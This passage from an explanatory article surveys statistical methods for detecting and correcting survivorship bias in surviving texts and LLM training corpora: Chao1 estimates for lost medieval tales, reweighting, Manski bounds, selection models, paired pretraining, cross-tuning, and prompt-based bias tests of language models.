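| Language | Surviving tales | In one manuscript | In two manuscripts | Missing tales (at least) | Survival rate (at most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 110 | 39% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 193 | 54% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 34 | 79% |
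| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 372 | 68% |

An extension of the method suggests that only about 9% of the manuscripts survive. Manuscripts disappear much faster than tales because a tale survives as long as one copy does.

German tales seem to have survived at about twice the rate of English ones. But both estimates are upper bounds, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 2.

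*On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) tested Chao1 with a simulation of the French tales. Scribes copied manuscripts at random for the first 250 years, and manuscripts were lost at random over the full 500 years. The researchers looked for rates of copying and loss that produced realistic results, such as the right number of manuscripts per surviving tale. At those rates, 40 to 50% of the tales and about 1% of the manuscripts survived, compared with Chao1's upper bounds of 53.5% and 5.4%.

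They then applied Chao1 to the simulated manuscripts, for which they knew the true survival rate of tales, and its estimate was twice that rate. Many of the simulated tales had almost no chance of leaving a manuscript, and Chao1 largely misses such tales. The error may be different for real tales, because real manuscripts are spread much less evenly among tales than the simulated ones were.

The same formula could estimate how many failed companies a corpus never mentions from the number that appear on exactly one page and the number that appear on exactly two. But websites often copy each other, so their pages are not independent sightings. With 300 companies on one page and 100 on two, Chao1 estimates that at least 450 are missing. If another site copies 50 of the single pages, the counts become 250 and 150 and the estimate falls to 208, even though the corpus covers no more companies.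 Researchers would have to remove copies before using the formula. The urn model for repeated crawls has a similar weakness.

### Reweighting the text that survived

Inverse-probability weighting corrects an estimate when the survival rates are known. Each text gets a weight of 1 divided by the survival rate for its kind. In the opening example, half of the successful ventures and a tenth of the failed ones left a text, so the weights are 2 and 10. The 50 texts about successes and 90 about failures then give

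(50 × 2) / (50 × 2 + 90 × 10) = 100 / 1,000 = 10%,

which is the true success rate. Knowing the survival ratio is enough, because counting each failure five times and each success once gives the same answer. The result is sensitive to errors in the rates, though. Someone who thought that a fifth of failures left a text would give each a weight of 5 and estimate a success rate of 18%.

A developer could use the same weights to set the training mix. But if the surviving accounts of failure are unusually dramatic, repeating them would mislead a model about what a typical failure is like, even though the proportion of failures would be correct.

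Weighting is unreliable when few or no texts of some kind survive. Suppose that 100 ventures succeed and 900 fail, and that each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a text. There is a 41% chance that none of the failures leaves a text, which makes the estimated success rate 100%. If one text survives, it gets a weight of 1,000 and the estimate is 9%. If two survive, the estimate is 5%. If failures never leave a text, their survival rate is zero and there is no weight to apply.

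In that case, only new text can correct the bias. Lee argues that unpublished failures are the largest unused source of human-written text about science, and that adding them to training data would correct the bias at its source. In the venture example, a developer would need another 360 accounts of failure to restore the true odds of 1 to 9.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, applied weighting to AI research agents, which search for documents, read a few and write a report. An agent that finds a supporting document early may look for more like it and stop before it finds any opposing evidence. The researchers wanted to estimate the average position of all the available documents from the few that the agent had read. Each document had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it supported. Their method first predicts the score of every document, then uses the documents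 the agent read to correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)].

N is the number of documents and K is the maximum number of search rounds. For each document the agent read, p is the probability that it would choose that document and s is the probability that the search would last that long. The estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are poor, as long as p and s are correct and the agent could have reached every document.

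In a simulation, the estimate changed by 0.75 depending on whether supporting or opposing documents came first in the search results, and the correction reduced this difference to 0.001. The correction worked less well on 200 questions from medical reviews, where each search had only four rounds. Its error was 0.189, compared with 0.174 for a simple average of the documents read. With so few documents, a single large weight can distort the estimate. Xiao and colleagues reduced the error to 0.158 by applying only a little over half of the correction.

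To correct the bias by reweighting, corpus builders would need to record the probability that each page survives filtering. They could do this with a filter that samples pages according to their scores, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. A fixed cutoff removes every page that scores below it, and no reweighting of the remaining pages can represent the ones removed.

### Bounds and selection models

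If nobody knows the survival rates, it is still possible to calculate the range of answers that fit the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and Xiao and colleagues use a version of it for documents that an agent cannot reach. Let m be the missing share of cases, A the average of the observed ones, and L and U the lowest and highest possible values. The true average is then between

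(1 − m) × A + m × L and (1 − m) × A + m × U.

Suppose we know that 140 of 1,000 ventures left a text and that 50 of those 140 succeeded. The overall success rate is then between 5%, if all 860 missing ventures failed, and 91%, if they all succeeded. This range is certain to contain the true rate of 10%, but it is too wide to be useful.

Assumptions about the survival ratio can narrow the range of possible success rates. If successes are at least as likely as failures to leave a text, the success rate is at most 36%. If they are between 2 and 10 times as likely, the rate is between about 5% and 22%. This method lets readers see how much of the result comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

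Selection models, which another economist, James Heckman, made popular, give a single estimate in return for stronger assumptions. They require a list of all the companies, including those that left no text, and some factor that affects whether a text survives but has nothing to do with how the company did. The web host might be such a factor, if some hosts delete old pages and others keep them. For an outcome such as yearly growth, the model is

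average among survivors = true average + c × φ(z) / Φ(z).

Φ(z) is the survival rate, written as the share of a standard bell curve below the point z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. The number c measures how strongly growth and survival are linked. The ratio φ(z) / Φ(z) is about 0.80 when half of the texts survive and 1.75 when a tenth do.

Suppose two groups of similar companies used different web hosts, and one host kept half of its group's pages while the other kept a tenth. Among companies with surviving pages, average growth was 13% in the first group and 22.5% in the second. The ratios for the two groups are 0.80 and 1.75, so c is the 9.5-point difference in growth divided by 0.95, or 10. The true average is then 13 − 10 × 0.80 = 5%, even though nobody measured the growth of the companies whose pages disappeared.

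This correction works only if growth and survival follow the assumed bell curves and the choice of host is unrelated to growth. If ambitious founders pay for better hosting, the two groups differed from the start and the corrected figure could be less accurate than the original, and researchers couldn't tell from the surviving pages alone.

### Training models on more and less selected data

Xiao and colleagues prove that, for research agents, correcting an estimate does not measure how the selection affected it. If researchers correct two searches of the same documents towards the same overall average, the results should match, however differently the agents searched. To measure the effect of the search itself, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches, varying how the agent chose documents and when it stopped.

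The equivalent for training data is paired pretraining, which the opt-out study used to compare two corpora. A dose-response design adds more levels of selection. If selection causes an error, stricter selection should usually make the error larger.

In a small experiment with their search queries, Gupta and MacAvaney simulated two levels of stricter selection by keeping only the training examples whose answer was in the first passage shown to the assessors, or in the first five. The first-passage rule would have kept only 8,192 of the 55,542 surviving queries in the development set. They then trained a search model, monoT5, on each version and compared it with one trained on the full data. Models trained on the more selected data were up to 9.9% worse on tests with more complete answers and up to 3.5% worse on an unrelated collection. The first-passage model was significantly worse on all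 four test sets, and the first-five model on three.

A harmful selection would produce this pattern, but the comparison was not perfectly matched. Gupta and MacAvaney trained the two models that used selected data but downloaded the third from its developers, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result. The experiment also tested how well a model ranks search results, which is quite different from what a language model learns about the world in pretraining.

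Pretraining experiments take much more computation. Under a common rule of thumb, the number of calculations in training is about 6 × parameters × tokens. That gives about 9 × 10²⁰ calculations for each of the 1.5-billion-parameter models in the opt-out study, and about 25 times as many for each of the main models in *Alignment Pretraining*. Testing three levels of selection, with three runs at each level to allow for chance, would take nine times as much computation as a single run.

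In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) say that pretraining the same model on different corpora is unrealistic and takes a lot of compute. They instead used a method called cross-tuning, which takes less. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds, and then measured 32 cognitive biases, including survivorship bias. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, so the biases came mainly from pretraining.

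Cross-tuning can show which stage of training a bias came from, but not which text caused it. OLMo and T5 differ in their design as well as their corpora, and either difference could explain their different biases. Adding text to an already pretrained model also takes little compute, and it can isolate the effect of particular documents. But it probably exaggerates that effect, because the added text comes last in training.

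A result from a small model may also not hold for a large one. FineWeb-Edu's filter helped a small model on one test but hurt a larger one, and larger models reproduced less of the skew in colours but more of the lean towards China's government. Researchers therefore need to repeat a paired experiment at several model sizes before extrapolating, and a trend that changes direction is a reason not to extrapolate at all.

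### Telling the model about the selection

A developer can leave the corpus alone and describe the selection in the prompt instead. This requires a model that can reason about missing cases. The main test of that dates from 2024, when Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models 1,000 business problems designed to detect survivorship bias. In each problem, between 90 and 95% of the successful cases had some characteristic, and so did between 90 and 95% of the failures. The models saw both percentages in one version and only the figure for successes in the other. They then rated from 1 to 7 how important the characteristic was for telling good cases from bad. The score was

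(rating with successes only − rating with both) / the larger of the two ratings.

A model that gave a 6 when shown only the successes and a 3 when shown both successes and failures would score 0.5. The average score was 0.41, among the highest for the 30 biases in the study. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and the largest Llama model 0.82, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.01.

A score of 0.8 is equivalent to a rating that falls from 5 to 1. The low scores are not necessarily good, because a model that rated every characteristic 6 would score 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have ignored the figure for failures. The larger models seem to have treated a characteristic shared by successes and failures as unimportant, but without the figure for failures, they didn't allow for failures sharing it too.

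Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models, and results for other biases suggest the old scores are a poor guide to them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on six other biases from the same collection. Only anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier, clearly matched the human pattern. Four of the other five leaned the opposite way, but each bias had only five problems, and the reversal was statistically reliable for just one. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases.

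*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a newer experiment that is closer to the problem of a skewed corpus. Models chose between two groups, one of which had more records. When the group with fewer records had the higher success rate, the models still chose it significantly less than half the time in seven of eight settings. When both groups had the same number of records, the models usually favoured the one with the higher rate. They could therefore use success rates, but often gave more weight to the amount of text.

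General warnings about bias don't seem to solve the problem. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing prompts on three models. The prompts lowered accuracy on Malberg and colleagues' judgement problems by 4.4%, although similar prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to think like a rational investor made their answers slightly more rational. Adding useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

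Supplying the base rate is more promising, but a model also has to combine it with the other evidence. The models in OptimismBench repeated a stated base rate correctly, but a stated starting probability helped only modestly in the biology test. Spelling out the calculation may help. If 10% of ventures succeed and experienced founders are twice as common among successes as among failures, an experienced founder's odds of success rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

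Letting the model do such calculations in code may help further. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten models on common errors in causal reasoning, including Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated traits appear linked because of how the sample was selected. Writing and running code improved scores in every category of error. However, the models had datasets to analyse, and code can't supply a base rate that nobody has measured. If enough outcomes are known, recalibrating the model's forecasts afterwards may be simpler, as in the biology test.

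### Which method answers which question

Training experiments are expensive, so it makes sense to start with methods that don't require them. If a fuller record gives a survival ratio close to 1, the selection being studied has barely changed the proportions, and a training experiment may not be worthwhile. If the ratio is far from 1, the next step is to compare the model's answers with outside data, as Plečko and colleagues did for the US population. A mismatch shows that the model is skewed, but only a training experiment can show whether the selection caused it.

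| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with a fuller record | What is missing? | A list of cases made before the selection |
| Chao1 | How many kinds are missing, at least? | Independent sightings, with counts of kinds seen once and twice |
| Inverse-probability weighting | What would the corpus show without the selection? | A known survival rate above zero for every kind of text |
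| Bounds | What range of answers fits the surviving text? | The number of missing cases and the limits on their values |
| Selection model | What is the true average, including missing cases? | A factor that affects survival but not the outcome |
| Comparison with population data | Is the model skewed? | Outside records on the same population |
| Prompts that show only survivors | Does the model reason badly about missing cases? | Matched prompts with and without the failures |
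| Cross-tuning | Did the skew come from pretraining or fine-tuning? | Two pretrained models and their instruction data |
| Paired pretraining, ideally with several doses | Did the selection cause the skew? | Several training runs that differ only in the selection |
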